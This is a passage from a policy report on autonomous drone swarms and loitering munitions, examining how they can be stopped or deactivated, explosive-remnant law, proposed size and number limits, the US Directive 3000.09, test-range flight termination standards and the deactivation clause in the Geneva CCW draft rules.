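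The drone groups known to have been used in combat have been smaller or less clearly swarms. In January 2018, 13 homemade drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it had stopped them all. Kallenborn classes this as a mass attack rather than a true swarm, and knew of no true swarm used in combat by 2020. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) reports that Israeli forces used the Legion-X system against Hamas in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. Claims about how well Legion-X drones cooperate come from the manufacturer, Elbit Systems.

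In September 2025, a Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. One scouted, while the other two carried small bombs and set the timing of the drops between them. The largest group the newspaper reported in combat had eight drones.

Russia used 8,836 one-way attack drones against Ukraine in 24 hours in early December 2026 and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola (2026), *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*. These totals cover the whole country, so they don't show how large any one group was or whether its drones coordinated.

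Some systems fall between the two. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that front-line units use to deliver cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The software helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. Because it plans the flights centrally, the operator can still manage all the drones from one place.

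### No single place to stop it

How hard a swarm is to stop depends on how its members coordinate. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes two broad arrangements. In a centralised swarm, a leader gives the orders, either directly or through layers of lower-ranking drones. In a decentralised swarm, the members vote on what to do, bid for tasks or react to their neighbours.

An enemy can cripple a centralised swarm by destroying its leader, and the swarm's owner can halt it by sending the leader an order. A decentralised swarm has no leader to destroy or command. When a few Perdix drones appeared to crash in the 2016 test, the others rearranged themselves to cover the gaps. Armies want this robustness because they expect to lose drones, but it also makes it harder for them to stop their own swarms.

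The owner's abort signal now has to reach every member. Suppose each of 100 drones has an independent 99% chance of receiving it:

*chance that all 100 stop = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%*

If each of 1,000 drones independently has a 99% chance of obeying an abort signal, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten carry on. A swarm designed to cover for lost members could treat the drones that aborted as shot down and reassign their targets to the drones that carry on. The abort would then reduce the number of attackers, but any of the original targets could still be attacked.

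The drones could instead pass the shutdown order to each other, so that only one would need to hear it from the operator. This is probably the best remote off-switch for a decentralised swarm, because it uses the same network that makes the swarm robust. Jamming could still cut some drones off from the others. An enemy who forged the order could also stop the whole swarm, which gives an army a reason to leave the feature out.

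Civilian swarms can be designed for recovery. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) want designers to include equipment for recovering the entire swarm, so that operators can withdraw it after a serious accident. Most loitering munitions are not built to return, and operators who withdrew a thousand of them would need somewhere to put the live warheads.

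Winfield and colleagues also write that a swarm has no common point of failure, which is true of its command structure but too strong in general. The members usually run the same software, so one fault could affect them all, much as a bad batch of detonators could spoil every M85 bomblet made with it.

Building limits into each drone avoids the problem of having to contact all of them to stop the swarm. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that people can restrict where and for how long a swarm operates. If each drone has its own timer, it should stop on time even if it cannot receive signals from the operator or the other drones.

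### What a supervisor can follow

UNIDIR considers direct control of each drone in a swarm "most likely, impossible" and concludes that people must direct the swarm as a whole. Individual control becomes harder as a swarm grows because the number of possible interactions rises faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might interact, while 100 form 4,950. If each drone can be in one of four states, such as searching or attacking, ten drones have about a million possible combinations, and the number for 100 drones has 61 digits.

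An operator can supervise a swarm without understanding every combination, but needs to know roughly what it is doing and how it will respond to an order. Verbruggen cites experiments in which operators struggled with both. Reports from the drones arrive late, and the swarm takes time to reorganise after a command. Repeated orders to regroup can scatter a half-dispersed swarm further, so the operator sometimes gets a better result by waiting, though waiting is a poor option when civilians have just come into view.

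An army could require a person to approve each strike and leave everything else to the software. Suppose a careful check takes ten seconds. If 100 drones find targets within the same minute, one supervisor can check only six in that time. The other 94 must wait, draining their batteries and exposing themselves to fire, or the supervisor must approve their strikes without checking properly. More supervisors would help, but they would cancel much of the saving that makes swarms attractive. Kallenborn thinks a swarm of tens of thousands could not have an operator for every attack drone.

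### When two swarms meet

Some of a swarm's behaviour emerges from how the drones react to each other, as in a flock of birds, and nobody programmed it into any single drone. Engineers can therefore test every drone individually and still not know how the swarm will behave. Hälterlein notes that even in simulations, the same scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state.

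Two opposing swarms are even harder to predict, because neither army can test its software against the other's secret software. One swarm might spread out to avoid being hit, and the other might treat this as the start of an encirclement and attack. Verbruggen worries that such misreadings could escalate a conflict, and that an unarmed swarm straying over a border could look like an attack. Altmann and Suter agree that fleets of small drones may interact in unplanned ways but doubt that this would lead to high-level escalation, since the drones have short ranges and small payloads.

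Recent experience gives some support to each view. The Baltic states treated a few stray drones as accidents, but when two or three dozen crossed into Poland in one night, Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. A government would find it harder to believe that a hundred coordinated drones had crossed its border by accident.

These problems may not be permanent. Verbruggen thought in 2019 that operational military swarms were a few decades away, but Israel used Legion-X within two years. She also wrote that engineers might eventually learn to verify how a swarm behaves. Until they do, an army can make a swarm more predictable by giving it a leader, but this also makes the swarm easier for the enemy to stop.

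### Failed members as explosive remnants

An attacker who uses a swarm to overwhelm defences expects to lose most of the drones while a few "leakers" get through and hit their targets. In *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War* (2018), the legal researcher Homayounnejad pointed out that defenders shoot down many of the others, and that any that fail to explode become explosive remnants of war. If armies respond to better defences with larger swarms, the number of remnants grows each time. Small drones can also look like toy aeroplanes, so children may pick them up.

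Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, writes that 75% of some types of drone used in today's attacks never reach their targets. This suggests what share of a swarm could be left live on the ground, before subtracting any drones that the off-switch disables. The figure is an upper limit because some of the drones explode when they crash.

The main treaty on such remnants is Protocol V to the CCW, which Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China have all joined. Under Article 3, whoever controls the land after the fighting must mark and clear the remnants as soon as feasible. A party that used the munitions but does not control the land must help where feasible. Article 4 requires the parties to record what they used, "as far as practicable", and share the information afterwards. Article 9 only encourages states to make munitions more reliable.

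Homayounnejad argues that these qualifications should excuse less in the case of swarms. An artillery crew can't know where each dud landed, but a drone may have satellite navigation, a radio and circuits that check its own condition, so recording is far more practicable. In a swarm, nearby drones might also log where one fell after its own radio had failed. This only works if the drones are designed to save the data and send it to someone, and a swarm that keeps radio silence to avoid detection would send nothing. Homayounnejad therefore suggests borrowing from the cluster munitions and mines treaties to require self-destruction, self-deactivation, self-diagnosis and parts that clearance teams can detect.

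### A drone that could start again

Clearance law is written for remnants that stay where they are. But a drone might land to save power, lose its signal and wait, or shut down in the cold and restart when its battery warms up. Choussat expects drones resting on the ground or on buildings could stay dangerous for days or weeks.

Protocol V covers two kinds of remnant. Unexploded ordnance is a munition that someone has used and that "should have exploded but failed to do so". Abandoned ordnance is a munition that nobody has used in the conflict and that a party has left behind and no longer controls. A drone that crashes into its target without exploding is unexploded ordnance, even if its computer could restart, because the definition does not require the munition to be inactive.

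A drone that is waiting for a target as designed is harder to classify. On a literal reading, it is not unexploded ordnance, because it has not failed to explode. It is not abandoned either, because a launched drone is hard to call unused and its owner may still be able to command it.

Two arguments could close this gap. The first is that a drone that has not found a target by the end of the fighting has failed at its only task, so it can reasonably be called unexploded. The second is that launching a drone that attacks nothing does not count as using it, so the drone becomes abandoned when its owner loses control of it. Both arguments fit the protocol's purpose, but a government that wanted to avoid paying for clearance could contest them. Neither is needed if the drone counts as a mine, because Protocol V excludes mines and the 1996 mines protocol has its own duty to clear them.

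The protocol would still be a poor fit for a drone that can move, because fences, warning signs and recorded positions are of little use if it flies to the next village. An owner who can still reach the drone could switch it off, or otherwise give the clearance team its shutdown codes. The duty to provide technical assistance "where feasible" arguably covers this already. A clearer rule would treat any armed drone still in the field when hostilities end as a remnant, whether or not it works, and require its owner to disable it or disclose how.

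### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn argues that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction, a category that usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He includes only armed swarms that move and select targets by themselves. His two main reasons are that an army can add drones until the swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties, and that current software cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. For example, a person with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to fight.

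The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped create *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about a fictional attack by tiny drones, to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". A handful of people could release ten thousand autonomous drones, whereas firing ten thousand rifles takes ten thousand willing people. Choussat adds that attacking civilians indiscriminately requires less capable software than fighting an army, because the attacker does not need to spare anyone or defeat camouflage. These are serious reasons to think that such weapons would weaken the usual limits on a massacre.

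One argument against calling swarms weapons of mass destruction is that almost any weapon can kill on a mass scale if there are enough of them. A United Nations definition of the term from the 1940s includes future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to chemical and biological weapons. A large enough swarm might meet that definition, but so might a large enough fleet of ordinary bombers. Kallenborn concedes that drones have no special way of causing harm, such as radiation or disease, and that defenders have many options, from nets to jammers. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He concludes that swarms could cause mass casualties but would be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons.

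Kallenborn's argument about civilians also depends on where an army uses the swarm and how good its software is. The same drones may pose little danger to civilians if they attack warships far out at sea. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, he called these swarms "inherently unable to distinguish" military from civilian targets. He is more careful in his full study, where he allows that future technology might make this possible. If it did, part of his case for the label would disappear, although the swarm could still kill just as many people.

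Kallenborn gives a swarm of 10,000 drones as one example that would pass virtually any threshold. In Ukraine, Russia used more than that many in a day without causing casualties on the scale of a nuclear attack. This is only a partial test, because his hypothetical drones carried large bombs and missiles, and many of Russia's faced soldiers with nets, jammers and guns. It does not show what would happen in an undefended city, but it does show that the number of drones alone is a poor measure of destruction.

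Calling these swarms weapons of mass destruction would restrict them less than the term suggests. Two treaties ban such weapons from orbit and the seabed without defining them, but no general treaty bans all of them on land. Kallenborn notes that the label might also make other countries more willing to intervene. Critics cited by War on the Rocks, a defence website, say that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq the term made suspected chemical and biological weapons seem as dangerous as nuclear ones. Applying it to drones could exaggerate their danger in the same way. The concern that a few people could release many drones is better founded, and a limit on numbers would address it directly.

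### Limits on size and number

Altmann and Suter propose five measures, from the most comprehensive to the least. If states can't agree on one, they should try the next:

1. Ban weapons that attack autonomously without meaningful human control, whatever their size.
2. Ban swarms of autonomous armed systems.
3. Limit armed swarms by the number of members and by their size, range and weapons.
4. Set a minimum size for armed drones, such as 2 metres across, and for missiles, such as 69 millimetres in diameter.
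5. Limit how many small armed drones and missiles each state may hold.

A minimum size would ban small drones and missiles, which are easier to hide, smuggle and produce in huge numbers, but would still allow larger drones that can carry larger warheads. If armies never develop sophisticated miniature weapons, terrorists can't steal or buy them. If states reject the 2-metre limit, Altmann and Suter suggest 20 centimetres for drones and 40 millimetres for missiles, or 10 centimetres and 20 millimetres if those also fail. Even the lowest limits would rule out insect-sized weapons and anything smaller that nanotechnology might one day produce.

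An inspector can easily check a drone's size with a ruler, but autonomy is hard to verify because the same drone can fly with or without a person in control, and its owner can change the software after the inspection. For the first two measures, Altmann and Suter therefore want each state to record its drones' sensor data and the operator's actions. The state would send a treaty organisation a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The organisation could later ask for a record and check it against the hash.

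This would expose a state that edited its records after an attack, but not one that faked them beforehand or left an attack out. Inspectors would also need to link an attack to a particular drone, which Estonian prosecutors could not do at Auvere. At Russia's rate of 8,836 drones a day, one country would produce over three million records a year, so the organisation could check only a sample. However, a state without an operator's record for a documented strike would still have to explain why it was missing.

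Limits on swarm size have a simpler loophole. If the maximum is 50 drones, an army can launch 20 swarms of 50 and coordinate them through software that an inspector never sees. Altmann and Suter suggest a "swarm score" that combines numbers, sizes and weapons, but acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to calculate it.

Altmann and Suter model their proposed limits on holdings on the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which allowed each of the two Cold War alliances 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. They point out that the treaty's definitions set no minimum weight, so they cover even tiny armed drones. By that count, Russia used up slightly more than a whole alliance's allowance in one day in December 2026. A lawyer might answer that a single-use drone is a munition, not an aircraft. In any case, Russia has left the treaty and NATO members have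 suspended it. Limits on holdings work best for expensive weapons that last for decades, and are much harder to apply to drones that factories replace within days.

Civilian drones complicate every limit on size or holdings. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have armed DJI Mavics, camera drones about 38 centimetres across that anyone can buy. A state could obey a 2-metre limit in peacetime while keeping thousands of unarmed quadcopters, then arm them when a war began. Banning quadcopters would also take them from farmers, surveyors and rescue teams. Choussat argues that past restrictions have largely failed because drones have many legitimate uses and rely on ordinary consumer parts. A limit could still stop states from developing purpose-built miniature weapons, which are harder to improvise than an armed camera drone.

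Military demand probably rules out the 2-metre limit. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine would gain very little from giving up its main defence, because the limit would ban most small front-line drones but still allow the Shahed, which has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and which Russia uses against Ukrainian cities.

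The 20-centimetre limit is much less demanding. Altmann and Suter found no armed drones that small in 2021, so no army would have had to scrap one, though eight types of missile already in service fell below the matching 40-millimetre limit. CCW members set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned the use of blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them. States then stopped developing them. A 20-centimetre limit would not have saved anyone in Ukraine so far, and an army could still release thousands of slightly larger drones. But it would be easy to adopt and simple to check for as long as armies have no such weapons. They may have them soon, since Choussat reports that reconnaissance drones the size of a fist are already at the front.

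## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers how the American military designs, tests, buys and uses these weapons. The directive is an internal policy, so it binds nobody outside the department, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

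### Out of time, out of area, out of contact

The directive's main rule on stopping requires a weapon that cannot finish within its intended time and area to break off or seek new input. The original version, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, limited only the time. The limit on area matters for drones like those that strayed into Latvia, which may still have been within their intended time.

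The commander chooses the limits on time and area, and the directive sets no maximum for either. A munition that searches 500 square kilometres for six hours complies if its commander intended this and it stops on time. The directive also does not specify how a weapon should end its attack. Flying home, crashing and self-destructing all seem to qualify, though they differ greatly in what they leave on the ground.

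The effect of a failed link depends on the type of weapon. An autonomous weapon may carry on, because by definition it needs no further input from an operator. An American drone built like the AI Molniya, with no antenna, could therefore comply with the rule on time and area. It would also have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

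A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Otherwise, an operator could select every tank in a district and leave the software to find and attack them. If the weapon's communications link fails, it may finish attacking a tank the operator chose, but it may not look for another. The directive's 2012 version had an explicit rule about lost communications on unmanned platforms, whereas the 2023 version relies only on the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

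The definition of semi-autonomous is looser for "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. They qualify if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. That is reasonable for a missile that arrives within a minute, but much less so for one that flies for half an hour.

### Testing, senior review and waivers

The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, it must check that the critical safety features still work. The 2012 version of the directive required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons kept to their limits, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more accurate, since tests cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave,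 but the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check the limits on time and area, the risk to anyone who is not a target, and the legal review.

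The directive also requires a review to convert an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, so a software update that let a piloted drone choose its own targets would need approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment such as incoming missiles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for waivers or require the department to publish them. A waiver covers only the review, so the rules on testing, time and area still apply, but the three officials do not check that the weapon meets them.

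Outsiders cannot judge how well the reviews work. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

### Whether the directive is still in force

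The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it since.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on adopting AI faster. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the memo calls for eliminating "bureaucratic barriers" and using AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said the memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment.

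That reading is probably too strong. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He probably would not have ordered an update to a policy whose central requirement had already been dropped. The January memo may still have changed how readily officials approve weapons or grant waivers, but nobody outside the department can check.

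The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the directive's definitions as current.

The June memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, quoted that phrase in a letter to Hegseth and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also warned that an adversary might cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights. Russian interference appears to have diverted drones into the Baltic states, which makes this scenario more plausible.

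Some members of Congress want to put parts of the policy into law, where the Pentagon could not change them alone. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That could be its most useful provision for off-switches, because almost no data on failures in use is public. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Both were committee texts that the House and Senate would have to reconcile.

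The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap drones quickly and in large numbers. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 directive applies to all such commands, but it makes the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, the directive should name it too.

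### What the directive leaves out

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so officials may have set figures for particular weapons. Under the directive, the military should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". American policy has been more exact about some other weapons. For example, it has set a 1% limit on unexploded submunitions in exported cluster munitions.

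The directive also does not require a remote off switch. Operators must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", but a procedure that works only before launch might satisfy this. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closer to requiring a remote switch because they call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. However, a munition that detected its own fault and shut itself down would probably meet that requirement without a radio link.

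An autonomous weapon counts as "operator-supervised" only if a person can step in and stop it. Some defensive weapons with this status are exempt from senior review, which gives developers a reason to include a link to the operator. Developers of munitions built for attack don't have this incentive, because those weapons need the review even if supervised.

The directive excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, so it has no rule for what remains on the ground. If a drone that waits beside a road counts as a mine, the directive does not cover it, and the Pentagon's interim landmine rules apply instead, including their 30-day limit for self-destruction.

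### The standard for an errant missile

American test ranges are much stricter about missiles that go astray during a test. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets requirements for the equipment that ends such a flight, for example by breaking up the missile, shutting down its engine or forcing it to fall. If a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs this equipment, the equipment's predicted reliability must be at least 99.9%, with 95% confidence.

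The standard also requires that no single fault can disable the equipment and that its power supply be independent of the missile's other systems. Designers normally duplicate the main parts, with separate batteries and cables, and mount the duplicates far apart so that one impact does not destroy both. If an aircraft that flies itself loses the termination signal, it must stay inside the area that the range has evacuated.

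Proving 99.9% reliability by trial alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and no range destroys that many missiles to test a switch. The standard treats the figure as met if the makers follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a prediction, and such predictions can be wrong, as the M85's faulty batches showed. Safety offices can also grant waivers and, on small vehicles, accept equipment without physical duplicates. Even so, the ranges have a published figure and an official who can refuse a launch.

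This is test equipment, and missiles do not normally carry it into combat, so a type of missile that can be switched off during a test flight may have no off-switch in war. The HARM, an American missile that attacks radars, went out of production in the early 2000s, but a team still builds termination units for its test flights, according to Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025), in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*.

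There are good reasons for part of this difference. A large missile can travel hundreds of kilometres and do far more damage than a munition with a few kilograms of explosive. American rules for civil space launches also set the standard according to the danger. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" safety systems from "reduced reliability" ones, and the launch rules require a highly reliable system when more than one casualty could be expected per hundred failures. A test range can also postpone a test if a battery looks weak, and no enemy is jamming its signals. A less creditable reason is probably that the people near a test range are Americans, while those under a weapon in combat usually live in another country.

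The difference is harder to justify once the number of weapons is taken into account. Suppose, for illustration, that a range flies 100 missiles a year and 5% go astray, while an army releases 10,000 munitions and 5% of those go astray. Both have a switch that works 99.9% of the time:

*range: 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 unstoppable flights a year*

*army: 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 unstoppable flights per release*

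On average, the range would have one unstoppable missile every 200 years, and the army would have one unstoppable munition in every two such releases. To match the range's annual figure in a single release, the army would need a switch that failed only once in 100,000 times. Each failure would probably do less harm, so the army may not need a switch that reliable, but the fact that the munitions are cheap and numerous does not by itself justify having no figure for the switch's reliability.

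### Objections to a remote switch

The most serious military objection to an off switch is that an enemy might use it. Ukrainian specialists could read the contents of a Molniya's computer, and an army that captured an American munition might likewise study its receiver, learn to imitate the stop signal and disable the weapons attacking it.

Authenticated signals largely prevent an enemy from forging the order to stop. With a digital signature, the munition stores only the code that checks orders, while the code that creates them stays at headquarters, so taking the munition apart would not let the enemy forge a signature. Each order must also apply to one mission and expire, or the enemy could record a genuine one and replay it later. Anyone who stole the headquarters code could still stop every munition that accepted it. Separate codes for each batch would limit the damage but give units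 more to manage during a battle. The transmitter may also reveal the operator's position, even if the munition's receiver stays silent.

Cost and weight are a stronger objection for the cheapest drones, such as the Molniya. The sort of duplicated system that test ranges prefer would probably not fit on one. Agte and colleagues describe limits on size, weight and power as a problem even for missiles.

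A timer or an area limit costs less, because the munition usually has a clock and some means of navigation already. But if the limit runs on the munition's main processor and battery, the fault that sends the munition astray may disable the limit too. NASA and the US Space Force avoid this with self-contained termination units that have several satellite receivers, motion sensors and paired processors. NASA first flew a test version in 2006, and the units are now standard on American space launches. Agte and colleagues want missile testers to adopt them because ground radio links become unreliable beyond the horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometres away.

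These units show that a built-in switch can protect the public well enough without a remote one. But like any timer or area limit, they cannot respond to changes after launch. A rocket also has room to carry them, which a smaller weapon may not.

Jamming is the hardest objection to answer. Early flight termination systems on test ranges relied on a continuous signal from the ground, and losing it for a set time could end the flight. Jamming alone would defeat a munition that worked this way in combat, as it would Stuart Russell's design.

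A compromise is to let the munition continue within a fixed area for a few minutes after it loses contact, and then end the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 8 kilometres in five minutes, which might take it through the jamming around a target. Nobody could stop it during those minutes, which would often be the last before impact. The operator would also have to keep transmitting a regular signal so that the munition could detect a loss of contact.

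None of these objections justifies leaving a receiver off a larger munition that flies for half an hour and already has a radio. The receiver would fail in some attacks, but a timer and an area limit could serve as backups. For the cheapest drones, a timer and a tight area limit may be the most an army would accept.

### The 2023 political declaration

The United States has also promoted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of international principles it unveiled in February 2023. One of its ten measures is a commitment to safeguards against failure, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The measure begins with "should" and gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard, so it is weaker than the promise people sometimes describe, that states will be able to switch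 their systems off. The Pentagon's own AI principles, by contrast, include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems in the commitment itself.

The declaration is not a treaty and has no inspections or penalties. Endorsing states agree to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate.

By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* did not include China among the main endorsers it listed in November 2023. Russia has not endorsed the declaration either.

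American support for such texts has since weakened. Hiebert reported that only 35 of the 85 countries participating in a 2026 summit in Spain on the military use of AI signed the joint declaration. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign.

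## The deactivation clause in the Geneva talks

The draft rules that governments discussed in Geneva had a separate clause on deactivation, unlike the American declaration of 2023. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all 128 parties to the CCW, worked on those rules from 2024 until September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. The group decided by consensus, so a single party could block any sentence.

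### The wording and its probable origin

The clause appears in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It says states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. This is one of five measures meant to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The other four deal with the chain of command, limits on the weapons' effects, changes to their mission, and where and against what they may operate.

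In den Bosch compiled the first version in 2024 from states' proposals, as he explained at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The two halves of the clause probably have different origins. The first half resembles the ICRC's request that users be able to deactivate a weapon in good time. The 1996 mines treaty defines all three built-in mechanisms in the second half, and the United States recommended the same three in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, as a way to protect civilians from leftover munitions.

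The ICRC, however, would accept self-deactivation only as a backup. The December clause lets states choose any of the three mechanisms, so a weapon with no receiver could rely on self-deactivation alone.

### What the clause allows

The word "should" makes the clause a recommendation. The draft also introduces the five measures with "inter alia", so they are examples of how to keep control. A government that fitted no off-switch could say it relied on a strict chain of command instead.

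"In a timely manner" has no definition. If a bus has just driven into the search area, the signal has to arrive within seconds, while an hour might be soon enough for a ceasefire. Grammatically, the phrase applies only to deactivation, so the built-in mechanisms have no deadline, and a munition that destroyed itself after a month would comply.

Unlike the 1996 treaty, the clause sets no maximum failure rate. A government could argue for a stricter reading based on the word "ensure", since nobody can ensure that a weapon will stop if its switch often fails. But without a figure, each state decides what failure rate is acceptable.

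Elsewhere, the draft makes a general recommendation to test these weapons, including through realistic simulations. A careful state would test the off-switch too, but the recommendation does not mention it or specify a number of tests. The draft also requires states to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war. States would not have to investigate a switch that failed over an empty field, although engineers could learn just as much from that failure.

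The draft also contains no duty to clear weapons that come down without exploding. The CCW's existing protocol on explosive remnants covers many of them, but a drone that is still waiting for a target may not be covered.

The clause does not cover some weapons because of how the draft defines an autonomous weapon. By September 2026, the definition excluded a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets themselves. Norway's delegate gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Such an attack could still last half an hour with no way to call it off. According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. Brazil proposed applying the exclusion only if the operator had also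 determined the circumstances of the attack.

### A drone with no receiver and a dying battery

A drone with no receiver, like the AI Molniya, can satisfy the clause only through a built-in mechanism. Its owner could argue that the battery is such a mechanism. When the battery runs out, the drone can no longer search for a target, which is roughly what self-deactivation means.

A stricter reading, under which an ordinary battery running out does not count as self-deactivation, is more convincing. The word "incorporate" suggests that the maker adds a mechanism in order to deactivate the drone, whereas the battery is there to power it. If an ordinary battery were enough, nearly every small drone would already comply and the clause would change nothing. But the draft does not define self-deactivation, so a government could defend the looser reading without obviously acting in bad faith.

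The result also depends on whether the fuze needs the battery:

| Drone | Meets the clause? | Can anyone call it off? | If it lands without exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, no built-in mechanism | Yes | Yes, if the signal arrives | May stay live for years |
| No receiver, self-destruction timer | Yes | No | Explodes later if the timer survived |
| No receiver, fuze that needs the battery | Arguably | No | Cannot fire normally once the battery dies, but keeps its explosive |
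| No receiver, fuze that works without the battery | Probably not | No | May stay live for years |

Even a drone whose fuze needs battery power can remain dangerous after it lands. If it lands intact with 50 watt-hours left, a camera and computer that draw 10 watts would run for five hours, or for about four days in a standby mode that draws half a watt.

A separate paragraph of the draft might restrict this drone more than the deactivation clause does. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A drone that hunts for propane tanks and cannot be recalled could well fail that test in a city, but might meet it over an empty stretch of sea. The prohibition adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

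### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

The December draft would also have states restrict how long and where an autonomous weapon operates, what types of target it may attack and how many times it may attack. These limits determine when a weapon should stop, and the deactivation clause provides a means of stopping it.

A time limit on a mission does not necessarily ensure that the weapon will stop when the time is up. If an army limits a mission to 30 minutes but the drone has no receiver or timer and its battery lasts for 90, the drone could continue its search for an hour after the limit. Unlike the American directive, the draft does not specify what the weapon must do when it runs out of time or leaves its area.

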